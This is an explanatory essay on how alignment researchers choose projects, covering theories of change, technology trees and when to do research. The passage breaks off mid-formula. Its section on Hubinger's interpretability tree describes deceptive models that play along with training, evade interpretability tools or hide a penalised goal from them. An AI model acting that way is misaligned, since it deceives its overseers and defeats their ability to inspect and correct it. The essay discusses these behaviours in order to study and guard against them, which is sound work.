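# Theories of change for AI alignment research, and how to choose research directions

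## What a theory of change is, and why alignment research needs one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are too capable for people to check easily. It differs from work on capabilities, which are the things a system is able to do. For example, being able to find a security flaw in a bank's software is a capability, while whether the model reports the flaw, as its user wanted, or exploits it is a question of alignment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, describes the aim as training models to be helpful and honest, because a powerful model that tried to manipulate and deceive people could do harm.

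Much of this work is for systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers call AI transformative if it is powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress, and they disagree about how near it is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that progress was uneven. Models kept gaining on some kinds of task, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none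 of the designs useful.

Earlier that month METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), took this as a sign that very little time is left. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, which show the systems completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Alignment researchers in late 2026 have to choose projects without knowing which view is right.

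A research agenda is a set of projects that share a goal and a view of how to reach it. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an old draft that Neel Nanda partly abandoned, describes several, including AI safety via debate. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question and a judge, who may be human, picks the winner. The agenda depends on the assumption that the true side is easier to argue when the debaters are evenly matched. If that holds, a person could get true answers out of systems far more capable than she is. Even so, the agenda might have no practical effect, because no developer adopts it or because developers solve the problem another way first. The agenda's theory of change is an account of how it would have an effect.

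### A term from programme evaluation

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the outcome it is meant to bring about. The term comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where, according to *TOC Origins*, Carol Weiss popularised it in 1995. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss explained it with a job-training scheme that teaches disadvantaged young people work habits and a trade so that they can find work. She listed fifteen "micro-steps" between the scheme and that goal. For example, the young people must hear of the scheme, sign up, attend and learn; jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby; and employers must hire the trainees, who must then stay. Any of these steps can fail, and many do. In the best cases, she reported, such schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. An evaluator who has written down the steps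 can find out which ones failed, while one who measures only the final employment rate learns just that the scheme disappointed.

The definition has changed little since. In the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a guide to evaluation for civil servants, a theory of change covers the causal chain from inputs to outcomes, the assumptions along the way, the strength of the evidence for each assumption, and the wider context. The evidence is easy to leave out, but without it a theory of change is just a diagram of assumed causes and effects. Patricia Rogers reviewed ten years of the method in *Theory-Based Evaluation* and found that programme theory was often used simplistically.

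A theory of change is a conditional claim that if a team does certain work, certain results will follow, for stated reasons, and would not have followed otherwise. People sometimes use the term for a goal, a research question or a forecast alone, but a theory of change has to connect all three. The debate agenda provides an example of each. "AI systems should answer truthfully even when nobody can check them" is a goal, and a dozen rival agendas could share it. "Do human judges pick the truthful debater more often than chance?" is a research question, and a team could answer it perfectly without establishing whether the answer matters to anyone. "There is a 20 per cent chance that a large developer will train its models by debate before 2030" is a forecast, and it could be correct without showing what any particular team contributes, since the developer might do it anyway.

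### Why alignment research needs one

Most scientists get by without writing down a theory of change. A chemist with a promising compound can leave the later steps to existing institutions, such as clinical trials, regulators and doctors who read the results, and a pure mathematician has no deadline. Alignment researchers have few such institutions to rely on, and they face a deadline without knowing when it is.

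Alignment researchers' first difficulty is that the system they care about may not exist yet. Nanda calls the field confusing because its members reason about future risks from a technology that nobody has invented. Weiss's evaluators could measure outcomes after a programme had run. In a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego, about 6 per cent more participants than non-participants had jobs after two years, and a follow-up at five years found that some of the gap had closed. Alignment researchers can't run that kind of follow-up on a technique for transformative AI before the technique is needed. They can test it on present models and argue that the result will carry over, but that argument then becomes part of the theory of change and could itself be wrong.

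Success is also hard to recognise. Asked in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, what alignment researchers had learned in ten years, Paul Christiano picked out the arguments about what a trained system is "trying" to do. Training selects for good performance on the training data, but a system may perform well there whatever it is trying to do, and more capable and knowledgeable systems can do this more easily. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of a good aim, and weakest for the most capable systems, which matter most. A team that measured its progress only by how well its models behaved could be wrong about that progress for years without finding out.

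Then somebody else has to use the result. A handful of companies, known as labs, train the most capable models, and many alignment researchers work elsewhere. A technique has no effect if it arrives after a lab has fixed its training methods or costs more than the lab will pay. Researchers' estimates of how much time they have depend on their timelines, meaning their probability distributions over when transformative AI will arrive.

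### Christiano's statement of 2021

Christiano gave one of the clearer short examples of a theory of change in alignment in the same session. He had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI (MATS, *Paul Christiano*), and he founded ARC in 2021 (EA Forum, *Alignment Research Center*). A reader asked him through what concrete pathways ARC's work would lead to a better future, and he answered mostly about the first projects.

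The first step in the chain is a research result. ARC would look for algorithmic ideas, or ideally a whole algorithm, that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would leave people much better prepared for later alignment problems. A team can check the first two properties within a reasonable time. The third is the reason for wanting the algorithm, but nobody could check it in 2021. Elsewhere in the session, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that it is possible to develop an algorithm that, on paper, looks like it should simply work for aligning powerful systems. He thought most people around him would give a lower number. His estimate is of whether such an algorithm is possible, and it concerns the more ambitious of his two targets, so it can't be read directly as ARC's chance of completing this step.

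The next steps are to show that the idea is valuable and to get labs to adopt it. Christiano was "reasonably optimistic" about both if the research succeeded. ARC would publish its ideas, talk with people at the labs, and consult for labs that wanted to implement them. It would also advise people who were pressing labs to take alignment seriously, helping them decide exactly what to ask for. This can influence even a lab that doesn't particularly want to listen to ARC.

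His fallback, if adoption proved hard, was that alignment researchers would still have a proposal they all felt good about advocating, and any lab serious about the problem could see what to do. In the longer term, he hoped that ARC's advice might become best practice, which labs would follow to look responsible to their employees, funders, critics and competitors.

The most important step in the statement, from an algorithm that works today to a better position later, is also the least supported. Christiano asserted it in his answer without arguing for it there. ARC gives some of the argument in describing its research. Its researchers expect modern techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up to large enough computers and datasets, so a method that keeps working at scale is worth adopting well in advance. They also grant that practitioners may adapt before the failures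 become catastrophic. In that case, the early work would have made little difference, even though it was sound, relevant and in use.

### The chain as a product

Christiano's steps generalise. Let R stand for "the researchers find the result", S for "it is still relevant to the later system", A for "the developers of that system adopt it", and D for "adopting it makes a difference, compared with what they would have done anyway". The probability that the whole chain holds is

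P(R, S, A, D) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(A | R, S) × P(D | R, S, A)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team has a 0.3 chance of finding its result, that a result once found has a 0.5 chance of staying relevant, and that developers would adopt a relevant result with probability 0.4. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, a 6 per cent chance that a relevant result comes into use. If developers would have found something equally good by themselves half the time, the last link halves this to 3 per cent. A small number of this kind can still justify a project if the benefit is large enough; one multiplies the probability by the size of the benefit and compares the answer with what the same people could do instead.

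What each probability is conditional on matters as much as its value. Christiano's requirement that labs be able to use the algorithm immediately raises P(A | R, S), but it also shrinks the set of acceptable results and so lowers P(R). A team can make adoption almost certain by building whatever labs already want, but it gains nothing if the probability of relevance falls to zero.

The product is only a rough estimate. If each of the three factors could be half or twice its estimated value, the true product could be anywhere between 0.0075 and 0.48. The exercise is useful for locating disagreements. Two people who put the same project at 1 per cent and 20 per cent may find that they disagree only about whether labs will adopt the result, which they can go and ask about.

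The formula counts only the ways a project can help, but a project can also do harm. Christiano thought that for someone making a serious effort to do good, the chance that the work will not matter is typically a bigger concern than the chance that it will be harmful on balance. Daniel Filan, another participant in the session, mostly agreed but pointed out that a well-meaning person might once have started AI research itself, which carried a serious chance of being very bad for the world. The top item on Christiano's list of ways his own research might do harm was that he might crowd out people who would have done the job better. That risk belongs under D, where it can make the difference negative.

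A more basic objection is that multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes almost anything look hopeless. Ten steps at 0.9 each come to 0.35, and a critic can always add more steps by splitting existing ones. Worse, a single chain leaves out other ways the same work might help. Nanda's draft has a category of "robustly good" approaches, which people support for many rough reasons, so the case for them doesn't depend on any single one. His main example is interpretability, the attempt to read what a neural network computes from its internal activity. Researchers who disagree about nearly everything else can agree to work on it because it might expose differences between models that behave alike, catch a misaligned system before its release, or make it easier for rival developers to cooperate.

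The objection is right about single chains, and the remedy is to write out the other chains too and combine them. Suppose three routes have probabilities of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03 of ending in a relevant result that developers use. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.97), or about 0.14. But routes are rarely independent. All three uses of interpretability require that people can understand a neural network, an assumption Nanda notes is often left implicit. If that shared step has a probability of 0.3, the remaining steps of the three routes have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The combined probability is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.13. Adding more routes through the same step cannot raise it above 0.3, so "it could help in many ways" is a much better argument when the routes do not all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

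Nobody can write out every route from research to impact, because some have not been thought of yet. Christiano was hopeful about certain mathematical agendas mainly because people might learn something useful along the way, though he did not expect to apply the algorithms directly. That is a fair reason to assign some probability to unforeseen benefits. But any project might have such benefits, so they give little reason to favour one project over another unless someone explains why it is more likely to produce them.

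### Whether the path is right, and whether progress is efficient

Weiss's job-training scheme could fail in two ways. The instruction might be poor, or it might be excellent but unable to reduce unemployment because the real cause is a shortage of jobs. Alignment agendas can fail in the same two ways, and evidence about one failure is little help in detecting the other. Papers, benchmark scores and the speed at which a team settles its questions are evidence of efficiency, meaning how much P(R) rises for each year and each million spent. Whether the path is right depends on the other links, namely what the later system will be like, who will build it, and which techniques must exist before others can. Some researchers draw the dependencies between techniques as a technology tree. A team can publish steadily for a decade on the wrong path, or appear idle for most of that time while on the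 right one.

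## Research as a technology tree

A technology tree is a diagram in which each node is a technique, and the earlier techniques it depends on are its prerequisites. The name comes from strategy video games, in which players unlock technologies in a set order. A path is a sequence of prerequisites leading to a technique that would make powerful AI safe.

ARC's research plan is a small example. Its researchers want to detect when a model is becoming deceptive during training and train against it, and they list the ingredients for doing so. One is a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, even if the function is slow and impractical. Another, which ARC marks as optional, is a tool for telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons. This approach fails without the scoring function, however well the other work goes, but it could still work without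 the tool. A plain list of ARC's projects would not show this difference.

An arrow in a technology tree can mean that a technique is impossible without its prerequisite, or only that the prerequisite lets researchers develop it sooner. Anyone who uses a tree to argue that a project is necessary should say which meaning they intend.

### Steiner's game

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner turned the tree into a game. Players start at the left of the diagram and unlock technologies, and nodes with stronger connections to their prerequisites unlock faster. Some nodes are forms of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), with safe ones in yellow and unsafe ones in red. As soon as anyone unlocks a node of either colour, the hastiest AI researchers start building it. The aim is to unlock a yellow node before a red one.

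Reaching safe AI first would be easy if everyone aimed for it, but Steiner's players have four different motives. Some do pure research and want as many nodes unlocked as possible. Some want to unlock a lucrative node themselves. Some rush toward the nearest superintelligence, whether or not it is safe. The rest want safe AI but have trouble coordinating. None of them wants an unsafe system for its own sake. If an unsafe node comes first, it is because it was nearer, or because work done for profit or out of curiosity happened to open the way to it.

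Steiner's advice depends on how strong a player is. A strong player, such as a company that can train the largest models, should take the shortest path to a safe node without passing too close to an unsafe one. The path should be short because others are racing. It should stay away from unsafe nodes because other players can build on what the strong player unlocks, and hasty players might then be only one step from an unsafe node.

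Steiner advises weak players, who can't decide where the field goes, to work out where the dominant paradigm (the approach to building AI that most developers follow) is likely to end up, and to do research that helps the safe nodes in that future more than the unsafe ones. In terms of the previous section's product of probabilities, a weak player has to get this forecast right for its result to be relevant, whereas a strong player can make its result relevant by building the later system itself.

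He adds several complications. Players can also act in politics, so a project might be worth doing for its effect on regulation or public opinion. Publishing brings money and prestige, which speed up a player's later research, but it also lets everyone else build on the result. Secrecy mainly helps players who are already strong and don't want competitors to beat them to a nearby red node. Organisations also differ in what they are good at. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, differs from OpenAI in more than size. Nobody knows the tree exactly, so long chains of research are hard to plan, and players tend to rely on rules of thumb based on what they can see nearby.

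Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would improve the chances of winning, given the state of the game and what the other players are going to do. By this definition, the same research result can be good while the profitable companies are far from any red node and bad once they are next to one.

A reader who commented on the game had previously used a simpler picture from the researcher Andrew Critch, with one fuel tank for capabilities and another for alignment. Most research fills both, in different ratios, and people lose if the capabilities tank fills first. Steiner replied that such ratios summarised his decisions but didn't help him lay out his reasoning. The tree is supposed to show where a ratio comes from.

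### Shared and separate prerequisites

Much depends on where in the tree a piece of work falls. Suppose a safe design and an unsafe one share a prerequisite that takes 2 years. After that, the safe design takes 4 more years and the unsafe one takes 3, so the unsafe design arrives in year 5 and the safe one arrives too late, in year 6.

An alignment team might halve the time that the shared step takes. Both designs then arrive a year earlier, the unsafe one in year 4 and the safe one in year 5, and the gap is the same as before. If s is the length of the shared step, a the length of the safe branch and b the length of the unsafe branch, the gap is

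(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b

and s drops out. If the team halves the safe branch instead, the safe design arrives in year 4 and the unsafe one in year 5, so the order reverses. But suppose that the safe design in fact needs a different branch from the one the team worked on. Then the dates are still 6 and 5, and the team has gained nothing, however good its papers were.

The value of saving two years, even on the right branch, depends on how long the unsafe branch takes. If the unsafe branch took 5 years, the safe design would not need the help, since it would arrive in year 6 and the unsafe one in year 7. If the unsafe branch took only 1 year, the safe design would arrive in year 4 even with the help, a year after the unsafe one.

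The calculation so far assumes that all the work on the safe design must wait for the shared step, which is often wrong. Suppose the team can do two of its four years of work straight away, and only the last two years need both that early work and the shared step. The safe design then arrives in year 4, a year ahead of the unsafe one. If somebody halves the time the shared step takes, the unsafe design also arrives in year 4, but the safe design arrives no sooner because its early work still finishes in year 2. Speeding up the shared step was harmless in the simpler version of the example, but here it eliminates the safe design's lead.

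*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people are unlikely to align AI that is smarter than they are without some science of how artificial minds work, but that this science would probably make AI more powerful long before it let anyone solve alignment. In the terms of the example, the science is a shared prerequisite, and the unsafe branch after it is much shorter than the safe one. If that is right, alignment researchers can't skip the shared step and wouldn't gain by hurrying it, so they should put what effort they can into the part that only the safe design needs. But the claim depends on the lengths of the two branches, which nobody has measured.

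An older debate about copying the brain has the same structure. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain and running a model of it on a computer, while neuromorphic AI borrows some features of the brain's architecture without copying anyone's brain. The two share most of their prerequisites, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the more dangerous. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that efforts to achieve emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded, so people who aimed at the safer node would reach the more dangerous one first.

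Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, looked for a prerequisite that emulation and neuromorphic AI don't share. He drew a tree that ends in emulation, neuromorphic AI and AI written from scratch. All three need computer hardware, and the first two also need neuroscience. But he thought only emulation was likely to need nanoscale neural probes, which would record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Faster progress on probes would therefore favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, much as halving the safe branch does in the invented example.

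Probes would also favour neuromorphic AI over AI written from scratch, which Eth didn't want. He argued that emulation and neuromorphic AI are similar enough to arrive at about the same time, while AI written from scratch might come much earlier or later. A few years' help is more likely to change which of two technologies comes first if they would otherwise arrive close together. The argument is clever, but it depends on several guesses about dates all being roughly right. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the part of Bostrom's book that covers these questions, warns against brittle arguments, and that warning applies to Eth's argument too.

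### Hubinger's tree for interpretability

Steiner's tree is a toy example, and Eth's has only a few nodes. In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew a more detailed tree for interpretability. He thought that developers who can't look inside a model during training have to get its internal structure right on the first try, and he doubted they could.

His main distinction is between best-case and worst-case transparency. In best-case work, researchers choose a part of a network and explain what it does. In worst-case work, they answer a question about the entire network, such as whether it contains a certain goal. Someone who understands 95 per cent of a network may still be unable to answer that, because the goal could be in the other 5 per cent.

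Hubinger also distinguishes inspection, which means studying a finished model, from training-process transparency, which means explaining how and why training produced that model. An interpretability tool is robust to training if developers can train a model on the tool's readings and still trust them. Suppose a tool reports that a model has the goal of collecting gold coins, and developers penalise the model whenever the report appears. If the tool is robust, the report disappears only if the model loses that goal. Otherwise, the report may disappear because the model now represents the same goal in a form the tool can't detect.

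Finally, some models might be deceptive, which for Hubinger means they look aligned because they are playing along with their training. Such a model could try to evade the tools. He combines these distinctions into eight levels, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Level | What researchers could do | What this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Explain most of the important parts of a finished model | Find out why a model gives bad answers, which speeds up other alignment work |
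| 2. Best-case training process | Explain most of the important changes during training | Trace a feature of a model back to the data or method that produced it |
| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Train on a tool's reading of a part and still trust the reading | Give chosen parts of a model chosen properties |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in a model | Detect misalignment other than deception |
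| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Explain how and why such a property arose | Watch good or bad goals develop |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Train a property into or out of the whole model | Correct misalignment other than deception, and perhaps prevent deception |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Explain a model's training even if the model tries to evade the tools | Detect deception as it develops, though not necessarily remove it |
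| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Train on the readings even if the model tries to evade the tools | Remove deception, leaving only the question of what sort of model to aim for |

An arrow in this tree means that the later level requires the earlier one. It doesn't mean that the earlier level is enough.

Hubinger's reasons for the arrows vary in strength. The arrow from inspecting a model to understanding the training process is nearly a matter of logic, since nobody can explain how a model changed without understanding it at some moment. The next arrow depends on an argument about gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps during training. If training rewards a model for looking readable to a tool, gradient descent may exploit any flaw in the tool. Researchers who know why a step changed a parameter can tell whether the network really became easier to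 read, so Hubinger expects robust tools to require an understanding of training.

Researchers could come to understand a whole network by explaining more and more of its parts until they had covered everything. Hubinger thought an easier route would be for developers to use the robust tools to train a network to be readable throughout, and then check it. Either way, he wanted researchers to be good at explaining single parts first, because people who don't know what it is like to understand one part properly can easily fool themselves about the whole.

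Hubinger puts deceptive models at the top because he considers them harder opponents than gradient descent, which takes simple local steps that people might learn to follow. A capable model could adopt a general policy, such as behaving well until something very strange happens, without knowing how its network represents its thoughts. But he grants that gradient descent has more direct access to a model's internals than the model itself has, and that developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it.

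This order creates a problem, because a tool that can check a whole model only if the model isn't deceptive may be of little use to developers who can't tell whether it is. Hubinger's solution is level 6, the ability to train properties into or out of a whole non-deceptive model. Developers could use it early to rule out something that deception requires (perhaps planning far ahead), so that a deceptive model never develops. He therefore treats level 6 as the tipping point, after which he would start to think that people could solve alignment. The plan fails if a model can become deceptive without the property that developers ruled out.

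Hubinger's tree shows an order of work but has no red nodes. Because it omits the competing branches and their speeds, readers can't tell from it whether the upper levels would come in time. A team that wanted to use the tree as Steiner suggests would have to add those branches and speeds.

### What a tree takes for granted

Choosing a project from a tree makes sense only if people can identify the dependencies before doing the research. Steiner himself got one wrong. He expected to find useful material in the literature on uncertainty estimation, which offers methods for judging how far to trust a neural network's output. He wanted to measure where a human concept stops applying, because an AI system that pursues the concept very hard may push it past that point. He surveyed the methods in *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* and found them less relevant than he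 had expected.

The methods Steiner surveyed estimate how noisy the world is, or how much models trained in the same way disagree. He doubted whether the training procedure was the right way to convey the concept at all, and nobody has a set of correct answers about human values to test that against. He attributed the mistake mostly to his own confused expectations, and he lost only the time he spent on a literature review. A team that had spent four years improving uncertainty estimates as a prerequisite for alignment would have been in the same position as the team in the invented example that worked on the wrong branch.

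People who study the same path closely can also disagree about what it requires. Eth's case for probes depends on his view that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and has to be studied in living tissue, which would make emulation unlikely without probes. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a route without probes that combined automated scanning of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. If they were right, Eth's separate branch wouldn't be required. Similarly, one reader of Hubinger's tree expected progress on single parts of a network to help little with the hard problems of checking a whole network. That reader's first prerequisite was a way to find chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through a narrow channel, so that researchers could rule out every other interaction.

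Uncertainty about the tree doesn't always favour spreading effort across several branches. In the invented example, suppose the safe design depends on one of two equally likely branches, and the team can save two years in total. If it saves one year on each branch, the safe design ties with the unsafe one in year 5, whichever branch turns out to be needed. If it saves both years on one branch, the safe design has an even chance of arriving a year before the unsafe one. With a different gap between the designs, splitting the effort could be better. A team therefore needs some idea of how far behind the safe design is before it can decide how much to spread its effort.

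Steiner's game also has fixed colours, but in reality people disagree about which nodes are safe. Eth wanted emulation to come before AI written from scratch, because emulated people could think fast and might be unusually careful and ethical, which would make them better placed than ordinary people to handle the more powerful AI that came later. On Eth's reading, Bostrom leaned the other way, because getting emulation first means going through two dangerous transitions. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's conclusion that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear when the second is included.

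People can disagree even about the end state. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published a *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*. "Multipolar" here means that many AI systems and many people share power. The tree starts from five goals, including a cooperative ecosystem of AI systems and privacy-preserving collaboration, and connects each to the capabilities it needs, the open problems that block them and possible solutions. Bostrom, as the reading group summarised him, considered a greater chance of a multipolar outcome a drawback. A commenter on the Foresight tree asked what would stop someone outside the cooperative system from building a superintelligence in private. If nothing would stop them, completing every node on the tree would still not make people safe.

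A node's colour can also depend on conditions outside the tree. A reader of Steiner's game pointed out that if the computers of 2023 were too weak to run an AI that could take over, every node was in effect yellow until better chips arrived. Another reader thought those computers were already powerful enough and only the right algorithm was missing. When somebody asked how the model handles such disagreements, Steiner said there was no simple solution. He said players should let other people's views influence them, both as evidence and because they need to work with those people, but should sometimes go ahead despite the disagreement.

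The value of a node also depends on how safe a technique has to be. The upper levels of Hubinger's tree require guarantees about the whole of any model. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* cautions that worst-case robustness on every technical question may be very hard to achieve, and that marginal resources may do more good elsewhere. Someone who accepts this will value nodes halfway up the tree that someone more worried about deception would regard as false comfort.

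All of this assumes that techniques carry over when developers change how they build AI. One reader of Hubinger's tree thought that researchers could probably reach his tipping point quickly for the small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The reader doubted that this would help with large language models, and said nobody knew whether success on those would carry over to whatever came five years later. If it did not, interpretability researchers would have to climb the tree while keeping up with new kinds of model. Alignment research itself has changed quickly, which gives this worry some support. A reviewer of the field who signs himself Gavin wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in his first five years in it.

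A new architecture could send researchers back to the lowest level of Hubinger's tree, but the levels would still make sense because they describe what researchers could find out, not the methods they would use. For example, whether anyone can check a whole model for a hidden goal is a meaningful question for any kind of network. Eth's tree puts all software research that leads towards general AI into a single node. The rise of large language models since 2017 happened almost entirely within that node, so the tree couldn't have helped anyone choose between research agendas for these models.

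Steiner thought that drawing a tree can be a productive way to build a strategy, but that some people will find other ways more useful. The right technologies to research depend on how a person expects the future to go, and drawing the arrows doesn't settle that. He recommended listing only the part of the tree that a project is likely to affect, and writing short stories about how people would use the result, including people who don't care about alignment. A tree that small has only a few arrows to get right, and a team can redraw it when it learns something.

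Hubinger expected to be wrong in places too. He warned that researchers would solve pieces of different levels in different orders, and he asked others to draw rival trees for comparison. Rival trees lead to different predictions. If Hubinger's lower arrows are right, each advance in explaining single parts of a network should make it easier to check a whole one, whereas if his critic was right, researchers could explain thousands of parts and be hardly any closer to checking the whole.

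## When early research is worth more than later research

Suppose a team has found a prerequisite for safe AI and is confident that it lies on the right branch of the technology tree. The team still has to decide whether to work on it now or leave it to later researchers, who will know more about the AI systems involved and will probably outnumber today's researchers. The decision depends on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows. It also depends on less obvious factors, such as how many other people will work on the problem before then and whether they can work on all its parts at once.

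### The case for waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the case for waiting to work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought that the further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to act on it. In his example, someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose an unimportant part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In each case she would have achieved more by working later.

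Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers might have tools that make it easier. He gave no calculation for the figure. In the first section's chain of probabilities, nearsightedness lowers both the chance that a result stays relevant and the difference it makes.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, went further, arguing that most of the effort on AI risk was premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he gave two general reasons to wait. People will know more later, and they will have more to spend if they save resources now. He also thought useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and in 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be built into the economy or on what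 terms people would buy it.

Some alignment researchers answered that they could at least build up a research field in the meantime. Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, it makes sense to start building a field only when the need for it is roughly as far away as the time it takes to build. His blog post *An Outside View of AI Control* similarly argues that people a thousand years ago would have achieved little by thinking hard about how to control complex firms and government agencies, and that it wasn't too late to start once such organisations existed. He also saw a risk in starting too soon, because years of public warnings might lead people to dismiss the danger before it became acute.

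Hanson allowed an exception for a scenario called "foom", which he had debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk. In this scenario, one small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The law, competition and social norms that keep today's organisations under control would be useless against it, so safety would depend on the system's initial design. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias in 2017 that foom was the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early, and that anyone who thought it improbable should mostly wait.

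Hanson did think it improbable, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The size of the steps affects the odds of an early surprise. If AI took a single step with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, which is enough to worry about now. If it took thousands of steps and researchers had completed half of them, the chance of it arriving next year would be far smaller. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson was puzzled that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still considered the work urgent.

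But early work can make sense without foom. Suppose AI progresses smoothly and becomes transformative in fifteen years, while a capable research field takes ten years to build. By Hanson's own test, people should start soon. His conclusion depended on his belief that AI was at least a century away, so it weakens as that estimate shrinks. He didn't allow for cases like the METR chart described in the first section, where the trend was fairly smooth but doubled every four months. His point about saving resources also applies better to money than to people, because a donor can invest a million dollars and have two million later, while researchers who spend ten years on something else don't grow in number.

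### Ord's reasons for starting early

Ord didn't conclude that everyone should wait. He gave four reasons why some kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them.

One reason early research can be worth more is course setting, which means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists for one risk when it should be training generalists. Every year until it changes course, it trains more people in the wrong skills, so an early correction prevents more wasted training than a late one.

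Self-improvement works similarly. A person who is going to take a degree anyway should take it early in her career, when she has more years left to use it. An organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits for longer if it does so early.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do much better until a movement runs out of people who are easy to interest. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred later hours, but he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or fall apart.

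The last reason is serial depth, the number of stages that people must complete one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a project contains s years of such stages and w researcher-years of work that people can share out, then n researchers need roughly

s + w/n years.

With s = 4 and w = 20, five researchers need 8 years and twenty need 5, while a thousand still need slightly more than 4. If transformative AI is three years away, the project will not be finished in time at any level of funding. But if s were only half a year, twenty researchers could finish in eighteen months, and it would be reasonable to wait for a late increase in funding.

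Of his four reasons, Ord was least certain about serial depth. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He couldn't tell how far ahead research on existential risk had to begin, or whether the head start was worth the danger of working on the wrong problem. This doubt is important because only serial depth favours doing technical research early for the sake of its results. The other three reasons favour recruitment, training and strategy. Nobody has measured s for alignment. Someone who expects alignment to need a series of conceptual breakthroughs, each building on the last, will put s at a decade or more, while someone who expects to solve it through many small experiments on a finished system will agree with Hanson.

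Ord advised doing more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the decade after 2014, and leaving more of the specific research for later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 for those who ranked among the top researchers), which left 25 to 35 years. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible, earn the subject some academic standing, or give a young movement something concrete to offer its supporters and donors.

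When the EA Forum recirculated the essay twelve years later, the person who chose it asked whether the field should have spent more of that decade on funding, influence and general expertise. One reader replied that good engines of growth had lost people and money several times. This is one person's impression, and a proper answer would need a comparison with what the same people achieved in research.

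### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord had suggested that quantitative models might help, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He thought Ord's picture left out an advantage that people alive now have. Only those already working can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will get a chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years.

He compared two problems. In S (for "soon"), roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years, by about 2035. In L (for "later"), it arrives in the fifty years after that. He left out longer timelines because present work would probably matter less in them.

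The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years and that each factor of ten is equally likely. If people do x researcher-years of work in total, their chance of success is log₁₀(x)/4. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 25 points but takes a hundred times as much work. The gain from one more researcher-year is therefore

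c/x

where c is a constant that depends on how widely the possible difficulties are spread. In this example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 0.011 when the total is 1,000. Cotton-Barratt left c out of his simple version because it changes the comparison so little. Even if the difficulty of one problem ranged over six factors of ten and the other over three, the two constants would differ only by a factor of 2.

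The value of extra work on a problem X is then proportional to

p(X) × n(X) / r(X)

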